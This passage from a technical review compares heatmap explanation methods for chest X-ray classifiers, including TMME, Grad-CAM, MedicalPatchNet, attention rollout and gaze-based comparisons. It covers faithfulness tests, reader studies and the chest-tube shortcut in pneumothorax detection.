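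The effective heat ratio measures plausibility. The researcher keeps only the part of the map above some threshold and computes what fraction of that hot area lies inside the expert's region. If the hot area has 1,000 pixels and 160 of them lie on the pneumothorax, the ratio is 0.16. The final score is the average over many thresholds. Unlike IoU, the ratio doesn't fall when a map misses part of the expert's region, so a tiny hot spot entirely inside that region scores 1.

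On SIIM-ACR, TMME reached 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11, so even the better map had, on average, more than four fifths of its hot area outside the pneumothorax. The scores are low partly because a patch can be wider than the pneumothorax. If the rim of air is 5 pixels wide and runs straight down a column of 16-pixel patches, a map that marks exactly those patches can score no more than 5/16, or about 0.31. The two other test sets use boxes instead of outlines, and boxes cover more area, which probably explains part of why their ratios are higher.

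| Test | Better score | SIIM-ACR: TMME / Grad-CAM | ChestX-ray14: TMME / Grad-CAM | VinDr-CXR: TMME / Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive perturbation | Lower | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Negative perturbation | Higher | 0.67 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| Sensitivity-n | Higher | 14 / 6 | 11 / 4 | 9 / 7 |
| Effective heat ratio | Higher | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.22 |

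TMME scores better in all twelve comparisons. On SIIM-ACR and ChestX-ray14, the 95% confidence intervals of the two maps never overlap. On VinDr-CXR, which has 43 cases, they overlap in every test except positive perturbation, so the only confirmation from different hospitals is weak.

### Maps from separately trained models

The last two computations follow a protocol from an earlier study by Arun and colleagues, covered in the section on retraining. To measure repeatability, the team trained the same ViT twice, produced maps from both versions for 1,000 SIIM-ACR X-rays with pneumothorax, and compared each pair by SSIM. The SSIM was 0.57 for TMME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM maps of the same X-ray from the two training runs had almost no structure in common. To measure reproducibility, they compared maps from the ViT with maps from a smaller ViT, which gave an SSIM of 0.47 for TMME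 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to show a doctor Grad-CAM maps from a ViT, since retraining the model with the same recipe would produce quite different maps. But a high SSIM is weaker evidence for a map than a low SSIM is against it. The paper's supplement includes a class-blind attention rollout that merges the heads by taking their minimum. Its repeatability was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for TMME, but it was less faithful by the sensitivity-n test on SIIM-ACR, where it scored 7.6 and TMME scored 13.9.

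### How fair was the baseline?

While developing the study, Wollek and colleagues tried four attention-based methods on their models and kept the best one, TMME. The supplement reports the rejected methods' scores on the same test sets and measures as the main results, so TMME's lead probably includes a little luck from the selection. Given the size of the gaps on SIIM-ACR, luck is unlikely to account for much of them.

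The Munich study made no similar comparison for Grad-CAM, which the paper describes only as using a single layer of the ViT. The choice of layer can determine whether Grad-CAM works on a ViT. *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules*, a study of CT scans, applied Grad-CAM to the second-to-last block to avoid the zero gradients of the final patch tokens. Another layer might have improved Grad-CAM's scores in the Munich study too. However, Chapagai and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM explained their own chest X-ray ViT poorly.

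For a hospital choosing a system, a more important gap is that the tests didn't compare a ViT with TMME against a CNN with Grad-CAM. The team trained a DenseNet-121 but computed all the maps in these tests on ViTs. This put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because the exact relation it has to the score on a DenseNet-121 is lost on a ViT. The results show only that someone who already has a ViT should prefer TMME to this version of Grad-CAM.

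### The reader study

The three readers, who also co-wrote the paper, were a board-certified radiologist with more than ten years' experience, a fourth-year resident and a first-year resident. They read 160 X-rays from SIIM-ACR, 110 with a pneumothorax and 50 without.

Each X-ray came with one map. Seventy had TMME maps, 70 had Grad-CAM maps, and 20 had control maps. According to the methods section, ten controls were artificial maps made from the expert's outline and ten were random blotches. The reader first saw the X-ray with the ViT's probability and decided whether there was a pneumothorax. The reader then saw the map, decided again, and rated how useful the map was on a five-point scale.

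The team deliberately included many of the ViT's mistakes. The model was wrong on 70 of the 160 images (44%), whereas on SIIM-ACR as a whole it found 83% of pneumothoraces and correctly cleared 81% of the other X-rays. Including so many errors is a sensible way to learn what heatmaps do when a model fails, but it means the study's overall percentages do not describe ordinary use.

| ViT's prediction | Ratings per method | TMME useful | Grad-CAM useful | Difference |
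|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, correct | 90 | 47 | 46 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, correct | 30 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Missed pneumothorax | 45 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| False alarm | 45 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 210 | 99 | 82 | 17 |

Readers rated TMME useful in 47% of cases and Grad-CAM in 39%. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated as if all 420 ratings were independent, runs from about −1 to +18 percentage points. Each map received three ratings and each reader gave 140, so the ratings are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. Wollek and colleagues call the study exploratory and make no claims of significance.

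When the ViT had correctly found a pneumothorax, the two maps were nearly tied, with 47 and 46 useful ratings out of 90. Fourteen of TMME's 17 extra useful ratings came from X-rays on which the ViT was wrong, where TMME had 41 out of 90 and Grad-CAM had 27. TMME had scored far higher for faithfulness in the computed tests, but the readers rated the maps about equally useful on correct detections, which are presumably the cases most people have in mind when they imagine a helpful heatmap.

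The control maps suggest why. Even for maps made from the expert's own outline, only 19 of 30 ratings on correct detections were "useful", while nine were neutral and two were "not useful". A radiologist who has already seen the pneumothorax gains little from having it pointed out, so there was little room for one map to beat the other.

### What "useful" means when the model is wrong

Suppose the ViT gives a low score to an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax. The heatmap might be warmest over the rim of air and draw the reader's attention to the pneumothorax the model missed. Or it might be warmest over the heart, which the reader might take as a sign that the model overlooked the lung edge. The reader could fairly call the map useful in both cases, but for opposite reasons.

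Usefulness ratings are also ambiguous when the model raises a false alarm, and here the potential harm is worse. A map that highlights a chest tube lets the reader reject the prediction, which Wollek and colleagues give as a main purpose of such maps. But a reader may give the same "useful" rating to a map that highlights a skin fold that looks like a lung edge, because they find it persuasive, and then make a wrong diagnosis.

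The readers' decisions, which hardly changed, can help to separate the two. On false alarms, the readers correctly answered "no pneumothorax" in 70 of 90 readings before they saw a heatmap and in 70 of 90 afterwards. (These figures come from subtracting the paper's results for correct predictions from its overall results.) Some readers may have changed their minds in each direction, but the maps had no net effect on accuracy. On missed pneumothoraces, correct readings rose from 49 to 51 of 120. Readers who called a map "useful" therefore mostly did not mean that it had changed their answer.

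The radiologists did not approve of every warmly coloured map, however. On missed pneumothoraces, they gave the control maps 4 useful ratings out of 30, against 22 of 45 for TMME. The paper is unclear about what these controls were. Its results table lists 20 "artificial" maps, ten on correct detections and ten on misses, and its text describes them as outline maps, but the methods section mentions ten random ones. The ten on misses may well be the random maps, in which case the radiologists could tell a TMME map from noise. If they were outlines, the radiologists mostly rejected maps that marked the pneumothorax the model had missed, which would be strange.

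With TMME, the readers' sensitivity, the share of pneumothoraces they found, rose from 83 to 86 of 135 readings, or from 61% to 64%. With Grad-CAM it did not improve. A gain of three readings is too small to support a conclusion, and the 95% intervals before and after (53% to 70%, and 55% to 71%) are nearly the same. The readers also saw the two methods on different X-rays, so differences between the cases could also have affected the results. The gain over the whole study was five readings, three with TMME and none with Grad-CAM, so at least two must have come from the 20 X-rays with control maps. That is a proportionally larger gain than with TMME. A second look can also reveal a missed pneumothorax without any heatmap, and the study has no group of readers who took a second look without one.

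The ViT's score may have influenced the readers more than any heatmap did. They found 77% of the pneumothoraces that the ViT had found and only 41% of those it had missed. Wollek and colleagues suspect that incorrect predictions biased the readers. This is plausible, but pneumothoraces that a model misses are often small and faint, and people miss those too. The readers never saw the X-rays without the ViT's score, so the study cannot separate the two causes. A later section covers larger experiments on clinicians' decisions, which are better suited to separating them.

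### The chest-tube shortcut

The team noticed that on some X-rays both TMME and Grad-CAM highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Other maps highlighted fluid, a shadow in the lung or the diaphragm. In a discussion after the study, the readers said the maps had helped them judge the model's strengths and weaknesses, and gave its attention to tubes as an example.

This is the strongest evidence for heatmaps in the paper, but it is qualitative. The team describes a strong bias towards chest tubes in the abstract, but did not count how often the maps highlighted a tube or compare the ViT's AUROC on X-rays with and without tubes. They might have been able to measure the bias, because Wollek notes in the dissertation that the SIIM-ACR annotators also outlined chest tubes.

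Other researchers had already measured the shortcut in other models without using heatmaps. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest tube, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a tube or not. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a tube, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated.

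Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically by grouping the test images according to the model's internal features. In one group with many errors, 17% of the pneumothoraces had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. So a developer can discover such a shortcut by studying a model's mistakes as a group. A heatmap also provides a warning about the particular X-ray on the screen.

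Models trained on CheXpert have the same weakness. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a classifier scored 0.85 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without.

The most direct test came from the same Munich hospital two years before the heatmap study. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Tubes were present in 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of those without any. One of their models was trained on ChestX-ray14, with outlines for about half of its pneumothorax cases. Its AUROC was 0.856 for distinguishing pneumothoraces with tubes from normal cases without tubes. It could not distinguish pneumothoraces without tubes from normal cases with tubes, as one would expect of a model that largely detects tubes.

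Rueckel and colleagues then trained a similar model on data in which every pneumothorax was outlined. Its overall AUROC for one-sided pneumothorax was 0.877, against 0.726 for the earlier model, and the advantage from tubes shrank. The new model scored 0.892 for pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.831 for those without, compared with 0.767 and 0.601 for the earlier model. The new training data also came from additional hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Still, training a model with the location of disease marked seems a more promising remedy than only looking at heatmaps afterwards. Bastian Sabel, the most experienced reader in the heatmap study, was an author of this earlier work, so at least one of the three readers knew about the tube problem before seeing any maps.

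The ViT's low input resolution may have made it more likely to rely on the shortcut. Reducing an X-ray from 2,000 to 224 pixels across shrinks a 20-pixel-wide rim of air to about two pixels, while a long tube with sharp edges remains easy to see. Wollek and colleagues acknowledge that subtle pneumothoraces may have become undetectable. In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), the mean AUROC over many findings rose only from 0.827 at 256 pixels to 0.842 at 1,024. However, the paper's comparison of Grad-CAM maps with experts' boxes suggested that low-resolution models rely on misleading features when a finding is small.

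Newer models still have this problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on X-rays together with report texts. They trained a simple pneumothorax classifier on its image features and got an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than the one from 2019, but the drain labels were partly unreliable. Of five X-rays the team inspected, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses the same shortcut, on CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, to test a way of making models less dependent on such cues.

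### Follow-up studies

In TUM's *More transparency for AI in diagnostics*, an interview with two of the study's authors, the ethics researcher Theresa Willem called the reader study a pilot and announced another with significantly more radiologists. The larger study's results do not seem to have appeared by late 2026. *Attention-based Saliency Maps for Pneumothorax Classification using Vision Transformers* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2026), a model description written for a radiology society's online catalogue, still recommends TMME over Grad-CAM, based on the original study.

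Two other studies give the computed results some indirect support. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) tested several methods on a ViT that classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, other infection or healthy. A relevance method of the kind Chefer and colleagues developed was the most faithful, and plain attention looked less accurate. Chung and colleagues (covered in a later section) found that methods designed for transformers outperformed both plain attention and Grad-CAM on medical images. Neither study tested whether the better maps helped radiologists.

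The study most similar to the reader study, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, used 3D scans. A radiologist rated heatmaps without knowing which method had produced them. Of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D CNN, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. A transformer's attention maps did better. But the two kinds of map came from different models, so Grad-CAM may have correctly shown that the CNN relied on the wrong regions. The Munich study avoided this problem by computing both kinds of map on the same ViT.

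## Agreement with radiologists' outlines and gaze

The Munich team compared heatmaps with expert marks for a single finding. On SIIM-ACR, about 16% of the area TMME highlighted lay inside the radiologist's outline, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how closely a second radiologist's outline would have matched the first. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured this agreement between radiologists for ten findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, and named their dataset of outlines CheXlocalize.

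### The CheXlocalize benchmark

The test images are 668 X-rays from 500 CheXpert patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for every finding labeled as present. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the single point that best represented each one. Scoring their outlines and points against the reference gives a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods, all on CNNs:

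- Grad-CAM and two of its relatives, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM
- Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which score individual pixels
- occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes

The researchers ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three CNNs (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the other four methods on DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists.

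Two design choices raised the heatmaps' scores. Each map was an average over many trained versions of the model, and maps from a single version had a lower IoU for every finding. The main IoU results also leave out findings that the model missed, so those misses did not lower the scores.

Even so, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark (95% interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outlines 81% of the time, averaged over the ten findings, so Grad-CAM's hit rate must have been about 57%. Grad-CAM did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% below the benchmark and its hit rate was 65.9% below.

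Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation, and more than double theirs on consolidation. However, the radiologists' benchmark for consolidation was very low. Their points landed inside the reference only 51% of the time, so the two groups of radiologists often disagreed about where the consolidation was. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

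Experts rarely agree closely on outlines. The highest human IoU in the benchmark was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Five radiologists drew ellipses around findings in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), with similar results. The average IoU between two radiologists was 0.75 for an enlarged heart but about 0.37 for consolidation. An IoU of 0.4 can therefore be poor for an enlarged heart but match the agreement between radiologists for consolidation.

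### Size, shape and confidence

Saporta and colleagues also looked at which findings the maps located badly. They measured the size and shape of each outline and rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1 within each finding. Grad-CAM's IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest outlines to the largest, and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most elongated. It was also lower for irregular outlines, which fill less of the rectangle around them.

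This is partly arithmetic, because a few misplaced pixels lower the score of a small region more than that of a large one. But this affected the radiologists' scores too, and the gap between them and Grad-CAM was still wider on small and irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues inspected the maps with a radiologist and saw that Grad-CAM often merged several separate areas into one large patch and ignored anatomical borders. Such errors are expected because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the X-ray.

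The maps' IoU also tended to be higher when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between IoU and the model's probability over all ten findings. If this held up, a clinician could put more trust in the map of a confident prediction, but part of the correlation comes from the scoring rule. For this analysis, the team blanked the map whenever the probability was below a cut-off, and a blank map has an IoU of 0. The hit rate doesn't have this problem, and it was positively related to the model's probability for only four of the ten findings.

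### A poor map or a poor model?

These results are hard to interpret. For example, the classifier detected support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point lay on a device in only 36% of cases, compared with 93% for the radiologists. Grad-CAM may have misplaced the evidence, or the model may have relied on ECG wires and stickers on the skin. These probably often appear alongside tubes and pacemakers, but the radiologists were told not to outline them. Saporta and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they advise against using heatmaps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image.

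In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger models produce better-located maps, as they might if weak models were the cause of poor localisation. They tested nine CNNs and two ViTs, with 7 to 303 million parameters, on two chest X-ray datasets and one of pet photographs. They used five explanation methods, including Grad-CAM but no attention-based map.

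The main measure is relevance rank accuracy. If the expert's region has 700 pixels, this is the share of the map's 700 hottest pixels that lie inside the region. A random map would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers.

In the COVID-19 dataset, the marked regions cover 18% of the image, so the score expected by chance is about 0.18. Grad-CAM's score rose with the size of the DenseNet, from 0.22 for the smallest to 0.32 for the largest. It barely differed between the smallest ResNet (0.26) and the largest (0.25), and was about 0.20 for both ViTs. Almost all of these models classified the images nearly perfectly.

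The pneumothorax results are much worse. The marked regions cover 1.4% of the image, so chance is about 0.014, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.009 and 0.024. No method scored above 0.033 on any model, although the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus note that small regions make the measure very sensitive to slight misplacement, but they also suspect that the models used cues outside the marked regions. Chest tubes are an obvious candidate for such a cue.

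The ViT results deserve less weight than the others because Cedro and Chlebus applied Grad-CAM after the last attention layer. If the classifier uses only the class token, as is usual, the patches' gradients there are zero.

### MedicalPatchNet: the map is the decision

Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to build a model that needs no separate explanation method. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts a 512-by-512-pixel X-ray into 64 square patches and runs the same CNN on each patch separately. The CNN gives each patch a raw score for every finding, positive if the patch is evidence for the finding and negative if it is evidence against it. For each finding, the model averages the 64 scores and converts the average into a probability.

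Suppose there were only four patches, with pneumothorax scores of 6, −1, −1 and 0. Their average is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The heatmap shows each patch's score, with positive scores in red and negative ones in blue.

In MedicalPatchNet, a patch's score depends only on that patch, whereas a cell of a class activation map depends on a wide area of the X-ray. MedicalPatchNet's map is therefore faithful by construction down to the size of a patch, but it doesn't show what within the patch mattered.

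This design reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Over the ten CheXlocalize findings, the mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same CNN (EfficientNetV2-S) applied to the whole image. Over all 14 CheXpert observations, it was 0.902 compared with 0.911, and it fell most for pneumonia. The model cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the image, such as an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs. If it relies on something that affects the entire image, such as the contrast settings of one manufacturer's machines, the map will look fairly uniform and won't show the source.

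Wienholt and colleagues compared the hit rates of two versions of the map with that of Grad-CAM on the whole-image CNN. The raw map shows the patch scores, and the scaled map shows those scores multiplied by the model's probability for the whole X-ray.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.493 |
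| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.490 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.464 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.648 |
| Widened heart and central chest | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.320 | 0.419 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.281 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.466 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 | 0.498 |
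| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.409 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.471 |

The paper's headline comparison is between means of 0.485 for MedicalPatchNet's raw map and 0.376 for Grad-CAM. The raw map beats Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings, and much of its lead comes from lung lesions and pneumothorax, which have few cases and very wide confidence intervals (0.50 to 1.00 for pneumothorax). Without these two findings, the means are 0.437 and 0.418. The evidence for the scaled map is stronger, since it beats Grad-CAM on nine findings and its mean without lung lesions and pneumothorax is 0.491.

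Grad-CAM also did considerably worse here than in the original benchmark, where its hit rate was about 0.57. In that benchmark, Saporta and colleagues used a different CNN and averaged the maps from many trained versions of it, so MedicalPatchNet outperformed a fairly weak version of Grad-CAM.

Which map has the higher IoU depends on which cases are included. When the model correctly detected a finding, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 0.227 and the scaled map's was 0.168. When Wienholt and colleagues also included false alarms and missed findings, the scaled map scored higher, at 0.069 compared with 0.052. A false alarm always has an IoU of 0 because there is no real finding to overlap with. A map therefore scores higher on this second measure if it stays blank when the finding is absent, which is useful but isn't the same as locating disease.

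Wienholt and colleagues warn against ranking explanations by location alone. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a model may use only its edges, so a faithful map can score badly. In one of their examples, the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax on an X-ray with a chest tube. The MedicalPatchNet map marked the tube most clearly, and Grad-CAM and its two relatives, applied to the whole-image CNN, also marked it, but a hit rate doesn't count this as a success.

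### Attention rollout against radiologists' boxes

None of these studies tested an attention-based map. In *Is our attention misplaced?* (January 2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle compared attention rollout on a ViT with occlusion maps on a CNN (ResNet-50). Both models classified VinDr-CXR X-rays as healthy or abnormal. Agreement with the radiologists' boxes was 94.7% for the ViT and 88.1% for the CNN. On a set of mammograms, it was 97.0% and 94.9%. The team concluded that the ViT's attention is "not misplaced".

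These percentages mean much less than they seem to. The team turned each heatmap into a mask of marked and unmarked pixels and counted a pixel as agreeing if the map and the radiologists had both marked it or both left it unmarked. Most of an X-ray lies outside any box, so most pixels agree automatically.

The share of pixels on which a map and a box agree can be higher for an empty map than for one that covers the whole box. In an image of 10,000 pixels with a box of 500, a map that marks nothing agrees with the box on 9,500 pixels, or 95%, although its IoU is 0. A map that marks the whole box plus 1,000 pixels around it agrees on only 90%, although its IoU is 0.33.

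Healthy X-rays make this worse, because they have no boxes and an empty map scores 100% on them. About two thirds of the VinDr-CXR test images were healthy, judging by the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Zhu and colleagues report. The ViT's agreement could be higher simply because its maps marked fewer pixels.

The two models were also trained differently. The ViT learned to fill in hidden parts of 6,143 healthy chest X-rays and was then trained further on the classification task. The ResNet-50 kept the features it had learned from everyday photographs, and only its final classification layer was trained on X-rays. Zhu and colleagues defend this as normal practice for each type of model. But the ViT was also the more accurate classifier (77.4% against 70.4%), so even a sound measure could not have separated the effect of the maps from that of the models. The study provides no evidence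 about Grad-CAM, because the ResNet-50's maps came from occlusion.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' eye movements

Besides outlines, which record what radiologists concluded, the REFLACX dataset records where they looked. The five radiologists dictated a report on each X-ray while an eye tracker measured their gaze 1,000 times a second. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used the 91 X-rays with recordings from all five. It turned each reading into a gaze map by placing a blurred spot wherever the radiologist's eyes had rested, with more weight for longer rests.

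The models were CNNs, some with attention gates. An attention gate computes a value for each position in the feature maps and multiplies the features there by it, so positions with low values count for less. These values form a heatmap, but they are quite different from a transformer's attention weights, and results for them don't carry over to attention rollout or TMME. The team compared the gates' heatmaps with Grad-CAM. A gaze map covers the whole reading instead of one finding, so they merged the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels into one.

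To see what score was realistic, they compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average of the other four. This interobserver baseline had a correlation of 0.632, while a simple mask covering the lungs and the area between them reached 0.637. Because the mask predicts a radiologist's gaze about as well as the other radiologists' average gaze does, an ordinary correlation provides very little information about a heatmap.

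The team therefore used shuffled metrics, which discount the places radiologists look at on every X-ray. They aligned all the gaze maps by lung and heart position and averaged them to get the typical gaze. The shuffled correlation is a heatmap's correlation with the gaze on the same X-ray minus its correlation with the typical gaze. The shuffled AUROC is the probability that the heatmap has a higher value at a point drawn from that X-ray's gaze than at a point drawn from the typical gaze. Chance level is 0.5.

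| Compared with the other radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Mask of the chest | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, CNN with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.529 |
| Grad-CAM, CNN without attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Better of the two attention-gate maps | 0.359 | −0.007 | 0.522 |

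Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. This is correct for the shuffled correlation, which was 0.029 for Grad-CAM and 0.028 for radiologists, but both values are barely above zero. The shuffled correlation is the correlation with other radiologists' gaze on the same X-ray minus the correlation with typical gaze. Before the subtraction, radiologists scored much higher, with correlations of 0.632 and 0.604, compared with 0.343 and 0.314 for Grad-CAM. Radiologists were also clearly ahead on the shuffled AUROC.

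Neither Grad-CAM nor the attention-gate maps were clearly better. On the CNN with gates, Grad-CAM had the higher shuffled scores, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the better attention-gate map had a slightly higher ordinary correlation. Grad-CAM agreed with gaze more on abnormal X-rays, where its shuffled AUROC was 0.538, than on the 17 normal ones, where it was 0.497, no better than chance.

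The method of merging the 14 Grad-CAM maps also affected how well they matched radiologists' gaze. Weighting every label equally worked at least as well as weighting the labels by the model's probabilities, and better than keeping only the findings the model had predicted. The team attributes this to radiologists having to check for abnormalities that turn out to be absent. The merged map that best matched their gaze therefore didn't reflect which findings the model had predicted, so it is a poor explanation of the prediction.

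### What gaze can stand for

Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, measured how well gaze locates individual findings. For 987 findings from REFLACX, they compared the radiologists' gaze with the ellipses the radiologists drew afterwards. In 99.5% of cases, the radiologist had looked inside the ellipse at least once. But a typical reading included 114 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), and most of a reading may have nothing to do with a given finding. The hottest point of the gaze map for the whole reading fell inside the ellipse only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a fixed map of where each finding usually occurs, which used no gaze data.

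Timing makes gaze much more informative. In the REFLACX paper, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues report that radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it. When Lee and colleagues kept only the gaze from shortly before and during the relevant sentence, the hit rate rose to 62%. Adding the usual location of the finding and words such as "left" or "upper" from the report raised it to 79%, and a small trained model reached 83%. The individual recording still mattered, as the hit rate fell by 28 percentage points when the team substituted gaze from other patients with the same finding and location words.

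Gaze can serve as a rough substitute for an outline when this extra information is available, and it is easier to collect because radiologists produce it while they work. Otherwise, a gaze map mostly shows how radiologists search an X-ray. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 between different radiologists' gaze paths on 41 X-rays, but some of this agreement comes from habits they would follow on any image.

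Gaze data also doesn't show why a radiologist looked somewhere. A long look at the top of a lung may mean that the radiologist found a pneumothorax there, or that they suspected one and ruled it out. *Seeing through experts' eyes*, the journal version, points out that radiologists routinely compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and that REFLACX contains no such comparisons.

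## Retraining and randomizing the model: do the maps hold or change when they should

Agreement with radiologists' outlines or gaze doesn't show that a heatmap depends on the model. Researchers can test this by keeping the X-ray fixed and changing the model. The heatmap should change if they replace the learned weights with random numbers. If they instead train the same kind of model again on the same data, most users would hope for roughly the same heatmap.

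Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran both the retraining and randomization tests on eight gradient-based methods and measured how well the maps located disease. They used 10,675 SIIM-ACR X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax and 14,863 X-rays with boxes around pneumonia from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition. The models were CNNs, mainly InceptionV3.

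The eight methods were Grad-CAM and the following:

- the plain gradient, which measures how the score responds to each pixel
- Integrated Gradients
- smoothed versions of the plain gradient and of Integrated Gradients, which average the maps of several noisy copies of the X-ray
- Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each step back towards the image
- Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM
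- XRAI, which divides the X-ray into regions and ranks them by their integrated gradients

### Heatmaps against models trained to locate disease

Arun and colleagues scored how well the maps located findings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which treats every pixel as a separate yes-or-no decision. At a given threshold, precision is the share of pixels above the threshold that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of that region's pixels that are above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

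The heatmaps were compared with two alternatives. The first was the average of all expert marks in the training and validation data, which is the same picture for every patient. The second was the output of a model trained on the expert marks to locate the disease. This model was a U-Net, which outlines regions, for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
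|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the expert marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Model trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average mark on either dataset. Grad-CAM scored below the average mark on pneumonia. On pneumothorax the two were statistically level, so Grad-CAM was about as useful for locating a pneumothorax as a fixed picture of where pneumothoraces usually are.

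If people want to know where disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a model to locate it. Results in their supplement suggest that this needn't make classification worse. Used as a classifier, the U-Net had an AUROC of 0.893 for pneumothorax, against 0.889 for InceptionV3, and the RetinaNet had 0.949 for pneumonia, against 0.936. The main drawback is that somebody has to draw the outlines or boxes. A U-Net's outline also doesn't explain what a separate classifier relied on, so it can replace a heatmap only for locating disease.

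### Cascading randomization

The randomization test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They showed that some popular heatmaps of photographs look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp boundaries in an image. An edge detector has no access to the model, yet its output can seem to explain a prediction, because the edges of a bird are also what a viewer expects a bird classifier to use. Cascading randomization is meant to catch methods that behave like this:

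1. Compute the heatmap for an image from the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

By the last step the model's AUROC is 0.5. If the map still looks the same, it cannot be showing what the model learned.

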